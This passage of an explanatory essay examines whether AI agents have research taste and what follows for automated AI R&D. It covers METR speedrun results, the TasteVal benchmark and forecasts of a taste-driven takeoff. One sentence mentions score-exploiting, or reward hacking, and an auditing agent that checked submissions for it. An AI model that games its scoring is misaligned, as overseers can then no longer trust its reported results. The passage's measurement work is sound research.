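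Large-scale search stops working for ideas like the correction to Kaplan's recipe, where the correlation between results at small and large sizes may be close to zero. For these ideas, the lab can run only tens or hundreds of tests, so choosing them well matters a great deal.

Trials that look cheap can also make up most of a project's cost. A speedrun attempt takes less than two minutes on eight GPUs, yet experiments made up roughly 70% to 90% of the agents' costs in most of METR's runs. METR blames its own setup, which gave the agents 32 GPUs to use whenever they liked. By contrast, one of the competition's most prolific human contributors spent about $3,000 on computing across 18 records, or less than $200 per record. One contributor told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

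### The apple-picking model

The calculations so far assume that every trial has some chance of finding something better. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, a large enough search eventually finds an idea of any quality. Cunningham and Shetty, at METR, drop this assumption. In their model, possible improvements are apples on a tree, and an AI agent picks them faster than a person but reaches only the lower branches.

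Let *λ* be the share of apples the agent can reach. People and agents find apples at rates *r*_H and *r*_A for each dollar, and the lab spends *x*_H on people and *x*_A on agents. Then

apples left = *λ* × e^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − *λ*) × e^(−*r*_H *x*_H)

The first part is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose half the apples are low, and the agent finds apples within its reach ten times as fast as a person does for the same money (*r*_A = 1 and *r*_H = 0.1 per thousand dollars).

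| Spending | Apples picked by agents alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 32% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 50% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 63% |

The agents are far ahead at first, then stall at half the tree while people keep going. A lab that can hire both should start with agents and switch to people once another dollar buys as much from either. That happens after it has spent

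(1/*r*_A) × ln[*λ*(*r*_A − *r*_H) ÷ ((1 − *λ*)*r*_H)]

on agents, which is about $2,200 here. With a budget of $10,000, the lab would spend the other $7,800 on people and get 75% of the apples, more than either could pick alone.

Running the agent a second time adds little, because the first run has already found most of the improvements it can find. Cunningham and Shetty made two loose estimates of how far agents could advance a well-studied optimization problem in March 2026, equal to about a week and about a month of professional work. On either estimate, a lab could not double the progress by paying for twice as many agents.

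How soon agents stall also depends on the kind of research. Cunningham and Shetty expect most of the remaining improvements to pretraining, the initial learning from raw text, to be hard to find, because testing whether a change works at scale takes so long. They expect agents to do better at improving prompts and the software around a finished model, where each trial costs little.

The model leaves out some things that would favor agents. In real research, a discovery can put new apples within reach. For example, a new training method comes with settings to tune, and agents are good at tuning. The model also leaves out the help that agents give people, so AI could still speed up research even if agents working alone stalled.

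### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun is the best public data for checking the model, because people have worked on one problem for two years with the same hardware and target. Contestants train a language model of about 124 million parameters on eight GPUs until its prediction error falls to 3.28. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half, a 31-fold speedup.

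The best-known contribution is Muon, from October 2024. It is an optimizer, a method for updating a model's parameters, and it reshapes each update so that a few directions don't dominate. It reduced training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. A small test like this can find an idea that matters at the frontier. Developers have since used Muon to train models as large as Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the model on which Muon's inventors first showed that it worked.

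AI systems helped with four of the 77 records. One, from the company Hiverge, replaced slow loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%. Another combined two GPU operations and saved about 0.9%. In April, METR (2026) sorted all the records into four levels by how unobvious the idea was, and put none of the AI-assisted records in the top two.

Comparing those with Muon makes agents look worse than they were. Muon was the third record, when there was still a lot of time to save. Six later human records that METR examined closely each saved between 0.3% and 3.1%, with an average of about 1.6%, and METR found that the AI contributions looked much like other recent ones. One of the AI systems also discovered that compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. According to premise 3, a narrow search should be bad at noticing that kind of anomaly.

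Deep ideas also contributed less to the speedup than Muon's fame suggests. By METR's classification, shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup, leaving about 1.5-fold for deeper ones. But many of the shallow contributions imported methods that others had worked hard to invent. One saved 30% by switching to a newly released library. An agent that could only import ideas would have done very well in the competition's first year, as long as people elsewhere kept producing them.

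### The expenditure horizon

METR proposed the expenditure horizon in July to measure when agents stall. It is the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the person does on larger ones.

METR first estimated what it costs for people to cut the record time by 1%. Two experienced contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together cut it by 9.8%, and other evidence pointed to about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost had hardly changed as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, so people had not yet reached the expected diminishing returns.

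It then let the six models work from the March 2026 record, with up to five days each.

| Model | Lasting improvement | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought about 4%. The maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of the two best models' gains and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 alone tried about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of a few settings.

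The dollar figures are sensitive to METR's assumptions. If people needed $1,000 for each 1% instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. METR probably underestimated the human cost, since one contributor also spent around 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. The starting program also contained some work by agents, which leaves later agents less to find under the apple-picking model.

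Still, the shape of the results fits the model fairly well. Agents made quick progress and then slowed down, while the estimated return to human work stayed about the same. The newer AI models kept improving, but their gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget added about the same amount.

### How much further newer models reach

A stall lasts only until a model arrives that can reach higher. Cunningham and Shetty include this in a second version of their model, in which agents work on AI itself and every improvement they find makes the next generation taller. Progress then sustains itself if

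density of apples just above the agent's reach × height gained per apple > 1

If the product is 1.2, each gain in reach leads to a gain 1.2 times as large in the next generation, and if it is 0.8, the gains shrink with each generation. Nobody has measured this product.

That reach has clearly grown. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that leading models struggled to reproduce known speedrun records even with detailed hints. By mid-2026, leading models were finding improvements of their own. METR's test didn't include that summer's newest models, but Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* did in August. It covered 153 runs with 18 models on a version of the speedrun that is scored by the number of training steps and lets contestants change only the optimizer and related settings. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that took 3,290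 steps. The human record was 2,600.

| Model | Gap to human record closed after 24 hours | Best result | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |

Fable 5 doubled its lead over the starting recipe after the first day, so it doesn't seem to have run out of improvements it could find. Its 2,726 steps would have beaten the human record of 2,990 that stood in May. It may have remembered some published methods, since METR found that models can recite old speedrun records, but memory can't easily explain why the models differed so much.

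Running more experiments doesn't explain the stronger models' lead either. When Prime Intellect compared the models after the same number of experiments, their ranking barely changed. Almost all of them found the same winning ideas. Weaker models dropped good ideas after a single unlucky run or a bug in their own code, while stronger ones reran experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas when the recipe changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that had each hurt results on their own and found some that helped together. So experimental taste made a large difference even in a setting that suits search about as well as any in AI research.

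None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. In its May experiment, Prime Intellect had tried to get new methods by requiring every idea to pass a novelty check, but the agents then failed to improve the baseline at all. The company can't tell whether the lack of new ideas comes from the speedrun or from the models. People rarely invent something like Muon either, so a few days may be too short a time to expect it from the models.

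There is also little sign yet that agents have sped up this kind of progress overall. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected seven public series on algorithmic efficiency, including the speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and a commercial optimization program. None had clearly accelerated by August. Labs may be keeping their best discoveries secret, and some of the speedrun's human contestants may have used AI without mentioning it.

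In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Searching further might not close this gap. The speedrun is entirely verifiable, so better results on it are good evidence that newer models can search further when given a score, but poor evidence that they can manage without one.

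Among problems whose answers can be verified, AI is no longer helping to solve only the easy ones. In 2026 a mathematician working with Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, one of 18 problems that Stephen Smale had set for the century. Mathematicians can check a counterexample even if they couldn't have found it, and they had long ago decided that this question was worth answering.

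But easy checking isn't enough by itself. All seven of METR's efficiency series have a clear score, and none shows acceleration. Reports of software vulnerabilities, by contrast, have risen sharply over the same period. In the data-transfer tool cURL, they went from nine in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026, and AI was credited in 15 of those. METR suggests that people may have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities, or that models may be better at it. If spending is the main reason, more search could still produce a lot of progress in AI research where a lab has a good way to score results.

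Open-ended choices are harder to improve by spending more on search. If a lab has to decide whether to spend the next six months improving its model's Zulu or reducing its invented citations, a stronger model may give it better advice. But the lab can't run both programs a thousand times and keep the best result, and even if it could, it would still have to decide what counts as best.

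## Whether taste in AI systems comes with general capability

A stronger model may choose better experiments because it is better at most things. Anthropic suggests that research taste might be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as they learned to explain why a joke is funny. If so, labs will get good taste by building more capable general models and won't have to develop it separately.

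The AI Futures Model makes a similar assumption, but its forecasters had no direct measurement of the link between taste and general capability. Jaffe and Sherburn published one for experimental taste in October 2026.

### How TasteVal works

TasteVal has eight tasks, which range from choosing training data to making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that solutions can't leak into training data. The nine-language task is one they didn't use. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one GPU and up to 120 hours in total. The model being tested describes one experiment at a time to a coding agent, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, and reads the agent's report before choosing the next. It can also search the web, watch the training curves and cancel runs that look hopeless. It sees its scores on one set of data, but its final result comes from another set, whose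 scores it can't see.

The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They had the same limits and coding agent, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. The baseline for each task is the best attempt by any expert. With three experts per task on average, the best would typically be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. On the AI Futures Model's curve for human taste, that is about 1.4 times as good as an average expert.

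The main measure, called the compute multiplier, is a taste multiplier with that best attempt as the reference:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a score ÷ model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of whichever did worse. Suppose the model does better and passes the expert's final score after 20 hours. The expert had 40 hours, so the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If the expert does better and passes the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so a model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one task and a quarter as efficient on another gets 1.

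This comparison works badly for models far from the experts' level. It gives the same multiplier to every model that scores below the expert's first submission, and it ignores anything a model does after passing the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5, then convert the results to the experts' scale. The figures for the newest models depend on that conversion, but comparing every model directly with the experts gives about the same rate of improvement.

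### How fast the models improved

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, usually with six attempts at each task. The table shows some of these models. In the last column, 0 is the score of a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the score of the experts' best.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
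| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

At a multiplier of 2.3, Opus 5.5 would need about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40 hours. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary. The interval around the multiplier is wide because multipliers on individual tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more, so a different set of eight tasks could have given quite a different average.

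The trend is more certain than any one model's figure. Until December 2025, the multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

Both trends can be right if scores rise more and more slowly as a project goes on. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose about ninefold and the final score about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose another eightfold, but the final score rose only 1.6-fold. Late in a project, even a slightly better score can take many more hours of computing. Part of the sudden acceleration may therefore come from models reaching this stage, without any sudden improvement in their judgment.

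The compute multiplier is still the right measure for forecasts that treat taste as a way to save compute. But with the experts' full budget, Opus 5.5 would get a final score only 14% better than theirs.

The models don't seem to have done well by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which was a problem for large-scale search. An auditing agent reviewed every attempt and flagged none of the final submissions from the four best models in the table.

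Thinking for longer also helped. Opus 5's multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep thinking during each experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient for 53% more money, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes the possibility of no gain. In these attempts it often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what result would make it abandon an experiment. The gain between the lowest and highest settings suggests that models can think for quite a while before the returns from extra reasoning diminish, though Sourbut expected them to diminish quickly.

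The models did all this without inventing new methods. Claude Fable 5 searched the literature and sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most of the weaker attempts tuned a known recipe, while most of those with a multiplier above 0.5 combined published methods in a new way. A few changed the structure of a published method. No submission had a component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best tenth of attempts.

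The experts didn't invent anything either. They tuned a known recipe in 20% of their submissions, combined published methods in 72% and modified a published method in 8%. A project with 40 hours on one GPU may leave little time or need for invention, so this result reflects the tasks more than a difference between people and models.

### What separating the researcher from the coder shows

In most tests of AI research agents, a bad result can come from a poor idea or from a bug. In TasteVal, every model and every expert works with the same coding agent, so differences in their results come mainly from the instructions they give it. Experimental taste can therefore be measured separately from implementation, which is some justification for treating the two as separate inputs in takeoff models.

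Separating the researcher from the coder could have put the models at a disadvantage, because a researcher who never sees the code can't spot mistakes in it. So Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80 alone and 0.84 with a separate coder, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and each attempt cost about half as much.

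A lab could apparently divide the work between two systems, a researcher and a coding agent, without losing much, but this doesn't show that a narrow system could be the researcher. Every system in that role was a general language model that read papers, formed hypotheses, interpreted reports and chose its next step, often for two days or more. A ridge regression couldn't have filled the role, because the coding agent needs a written description of each experiment.

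TasteVal therefore separates taste from implementation, but not from breadth or agency. It also doesn't measure how much breadth the role requires, because all eight tasks are about machine learning, and a model with little knowledge of other fields might have done just as well.

### How closely taste follows general capability

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared each model's multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8). Before GPT-5.2, each doubling took 15.7 points. One straight line before GPT-5.2 and another after it fit the data closely, so more capable models tend to have better experimental taste.

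The change in slope is harder to explain. If taste were simply a result of general capability, one point on the index should add about as much taste in 2026 as in 2024, but it now adds more than three times as many doublings. General progress also sped up, but about 20 months before the change in taste. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Developers may have begun training models on work that more closely resembles research, or the flattening of score curves may account for much of this change too.

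General capability may help most when the measure of success is unclear. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and validation data from the models and told them only that a score existed. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5, an older model, fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the scoring rule throughout, so the comparison with them is unfair to the models.

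Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Premise 3, that a system with one space and one measure can't choose well, rests partly on the need to replace a bad measure. Both of these general models could make a new measure, and the more capable one was better at it. But they knew a score existed and had a description of the task, which is much more than a lab knows when it decides what to work on.

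In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between successive scores in that attempt. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61. Because identical runs differ by chance, the lowest possible error is at least 0.21. The best models' error is now about halfway between those two figures and has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since 2024.

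Models have therefore become much more efficient researchers while getting only slightly better at predicting results. A small improvement in prediction may save a lot of compute, or the newest models' advantage may come mostly from proposing better experiments and drawing better conclusions from them.

### What this does to the takeoff forecasts

In Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings for the AI Futures Model, taste doubled with about every 8-point gain on Epoch AI's index. Jaffe and Sherburn changed this to 4.6 points and ran the model 10,000 times. The share of simulations with a taste-only singularity, where better taste alone keeps speeding up progress, rose from 51% to 88%. The median arrival date of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that it arrives before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

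A similar change would also turn Lifland's more cautious median case into a taste-only singularity. In the median case, taste improves more slowly than ideas get harder to find (*m* is 0.248 and *β* is 0.315). Multiplying *m* by 8 ÷ 4.6 raises it to 0.43, above *β*. Each doubling of taste would then take about 0.83 times as long as the last, instead of 1.2 times.

Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. They assume the trend since December 2025 will continue, and that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on tasks that need one GPU and give quick, reliable scores. They also assume the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate. They use Kokotajlo's values for the other settings.

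The new estimate is also less certain than the jump from 51% to 88% suggests. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes the 8 that Kokotajlo was already using. The forecast depends on less than a year of data, because the same calculation using only models released before GPT-5.2 gives 15.7 points and a slower takeoff than Kokotajlo expected.

Jaffe and Sherburn did a similar calculation with Cunningham and colleagues' economic model, which leaves out taste. In that model, algorithmic progress becomes self-sustaining if research effort grows by more than 0.154 for each point on the index (on a logarithmic scale), and Cunningham and colleagues estimated about 0.09. A doubling of taste every 4.6 points makes experiment compute go further by

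ln 2 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.151 per point

With this added, progress sustains itself for most of the returns to better researchers that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. But this requires a lab where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only for returns in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the spending.

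### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

The assumption that problem selection improves as fast as experimental taste is hard to check because nobody has a comparable benchmark for problem selection. Several smaller tests cover related skills, but their results are much less clear.

Opus 5 was slightly more efficient than the best experts in TasteVal, although the interval for its relative efficiency includes 1, which would mean they were equally efficient. But it did little better than chance in Baig and colleagues' test of predicting which AI safety proposals researchers prefer. That test is small, but the two results suggest that a general model can be good at choosing experiments without sharing researchers' views about which projects are worth doing.

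Researchers don't agree much about that either. Baig and colleagues had a language model write 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The published test keeps only pairs where one researcher felt confident after the discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Researchers agree on an estimated 77% of these clearer pairs.

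Fable 5, the best model, was right on 48% of pairs at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. Baig and colleagues report that it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. The models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Some of the gap between models and researchers may therefore come from a habit that is useful in a chatbot, and a developer could change that habit without making the model more capable in general.

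Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might have been right. Si and colleagues found that experts' opinions of untested ideas poorly predicted how those ideas turned out. A model that agrees with experts can save a lab's researchers time, but its agreement is weaker evidence of taste than TasteVal's measured results.

Anthropic ran a different test based on real outcomes, using 129 moments from its researchers' coding sessions between January and March 2026. It chose moments after which the researcher went in a direction that didn't work out for a while. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The suggestion from Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, was judged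 better 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

These figures exaggerate how well the models compare with people, because Anthropic picked moments where people had erred. On another 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Suppose Mythos Preview would also win 20% of those, and that a share *p* of all a researcher's choices have room for improvement. The model would then make the better choice more than half the time if

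0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) > 0.5, so *p* > 0.68

A lab that let the model choose every step would usually gain only if about two thirds of its researchers' choices were mistaken or mediocre. If researchers knew when to ask the model for help, the lab could gain even if a much smaller share of their choices were that poor. The test is still good evidence of progress, since newer models did better on the same moments.

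### Choosing what to study next

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested something closer to problem selection. They gave eight models the goals and results of recent machine learning papers, each with two possible next projects. One project was recommended in the paper itself, and the other came from a similar paper. Each model saw the 80 pairs in both orders, and a choice counted only if it stayed the same. The models chose the paper's own recommendation in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

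In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction 61.1% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so their score is best compared with a model's average over both orders. That average must be about 75% for the best model and between 54% and 59% for the worst, based on the published ranges. But the people answered only 23 of the 80 questions, so this comparison is very rough. Trehan and Chopra don't compare the people and the models directly.

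In 80% of the pairs, the authors' direction was more similar in wording to the description of the original project than the other option was. A simple program that always picked the more similar option would therefore agree with the authors more often than any of the eight general models did. That wouldn't mean the program had better taste, because authors tend to recommend extensions of their own work, and the other project might have been more valuable. Trehan and Chopra accordingly treat the models' disagreements as preferences rather than errors.

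*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) required models to come up with experiments as well as choose among them. Six models, including Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked them. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of several copies. Coding agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three other AI systems judged the results.

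The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. About three in five of the four larger models' experiments met this standard, compared with about one in five of the two smaller models'. The larger models were thus better at proposing worthwhile experiments, although only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same check first, both alone and in teams.

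Choosing among their own ideas was harder. The model's top choice was also the judges' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. This is weak evidence of taste, because taking whichever experiment the model had written first worked almost as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (95% interval from −8 to 15). Models tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank them highly. Their top choices were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

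The models' predictions were better than guessing from the usual pass rate, but a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and the five descriptions. Designing the experiments therefore doesn't seem to have helped the models predict the outcomes. Kanke had no human comparison, and the judges were AI systems, including two of the six models. The models also knew that every experiment would run, so they had less reason to rank carefully than a lab with limited compute would.

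Models of similar general ability also had quite different preferences, so a single scale on which taste rises with capability can't fully describe them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed about two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way, and they set stricter tests, which were passed less often. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the original papers, but the reviewers more often recommended a larger study for their experiments.

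### Comparing proposals with what people did next

*IdeaTaste* covers the most proposals, more than 90,000, and gives the weakest support for a link between taste and capability. Six language models wrote research proposals after being given access to the literature in four fields up to the end of 2025. *IdeaTaste* compared their proposals with papers people published in 2026 and, as a baseline, measured how similar those papers were to one another.

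The proposals reached 26% of that human level for the earlier work they cited and 18% for their ideas. More capable models didn't do better. The two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four newer ones reached 14%, even though the newer models' training data might have included some of the 2026 papers. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most ideas.

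Matching what people publish is a doubtful measure of taste, since a good idea that nobody else had would count as a miss. Eleven reviewers therefore read 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They gave the papers an average overall score of 49 out of 100 and the AI proposals 39. Llama 4 Scout, the model that best matched human ideas, scored lowest of the six at 22. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest at 47, although reviewers thought its proposals were less likely to succeed than the papers.

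The proposals that matched no human paper generally did worst on feasibility and expected success, so they were less likely to be good ideas that people had overlooked. When *IdeaTaste* increased the number of proposals by up to 17 times, the match with human ideas rose slowly and leveled off well below the human level. This is some evidence for premise 2, that more attempts can't make up for worse choices, at least when nobody tests the ideas along the way.

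The models were also much more likely to pick a problem that people went on to study than to propose the approach those people took. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because human papers also share problems far more often than approaches. In machine learning systems, 28% of the 2026 papers had a close match on the problem and only 4% on the approach. The difference is still a reason to doubt that choosing the problem is always the last and hardest part of taste to automate.

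The proposals were untested plans, whereas the papers had finished results. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026, and a frontier model might do much better. But the better models in this group came no closer to the human level on ideas than the worse ones did, which suggests that taste doesn't rise steadily with general capability.

### Whether generality is necessary or just the usual route

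The best evidence that taste follows general capability is TasteVal, which covers only experimental taste and only general language models. A strong correlation between taste and capability among these models can't show that taste requires a general system. Taller children in a primary school tend to read better because they are older, not because reading requires height. Newer language models may likewise have better taste because developers improved several things at once, including by giving the models more practice at long technical projects.

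Some parts of taste don't require generality, since small forecasters and simple statistical methods can rank ideas and experiments when they have the right data. The case for generality is stronger for other parts, such as thinking of experiments, interpreting unexpected results, and inventing a measure when none is available. In these tests, only general models did those things, and the more capable ones usually did them better. However, the models needed extensive knowledge of machine learning, which is much less than the ability to do all of a human researcher's cognitive work.

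A direct test would be to train a small model only on machine learning papers and experiment records, have it direct TasteVal's coding agent, and compare it with a general model that is equally good at predicting text about machine learning. If the small model did as well, training beyond the field would add little. If it did much worse, particularly with the scoring rule hidden, premise 3 would have much stronger support than it does now. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test a system of this kind.

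Labs may have little reason to build a specialized system for experimental taste. They already train general models to sell, and those models have gained it, though Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that developers aren't yet training for it directly. General capability can therefore be the usual route without being the only one. A specialized system would be worth building where it is cheaper or more accurate, as some specialized forecasters already are.

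It is much less clear that problem selection will also improve with general capability. Larger models propose better experiments in Kanke's test, but the test doesn't show that they can pick the best of their own ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, newer models were no closer than older ones to what researchers chose to do. A lab that waits for general capability to supply this judgment may get a system that is excellent at experiments but still needs people to tell it what to study.
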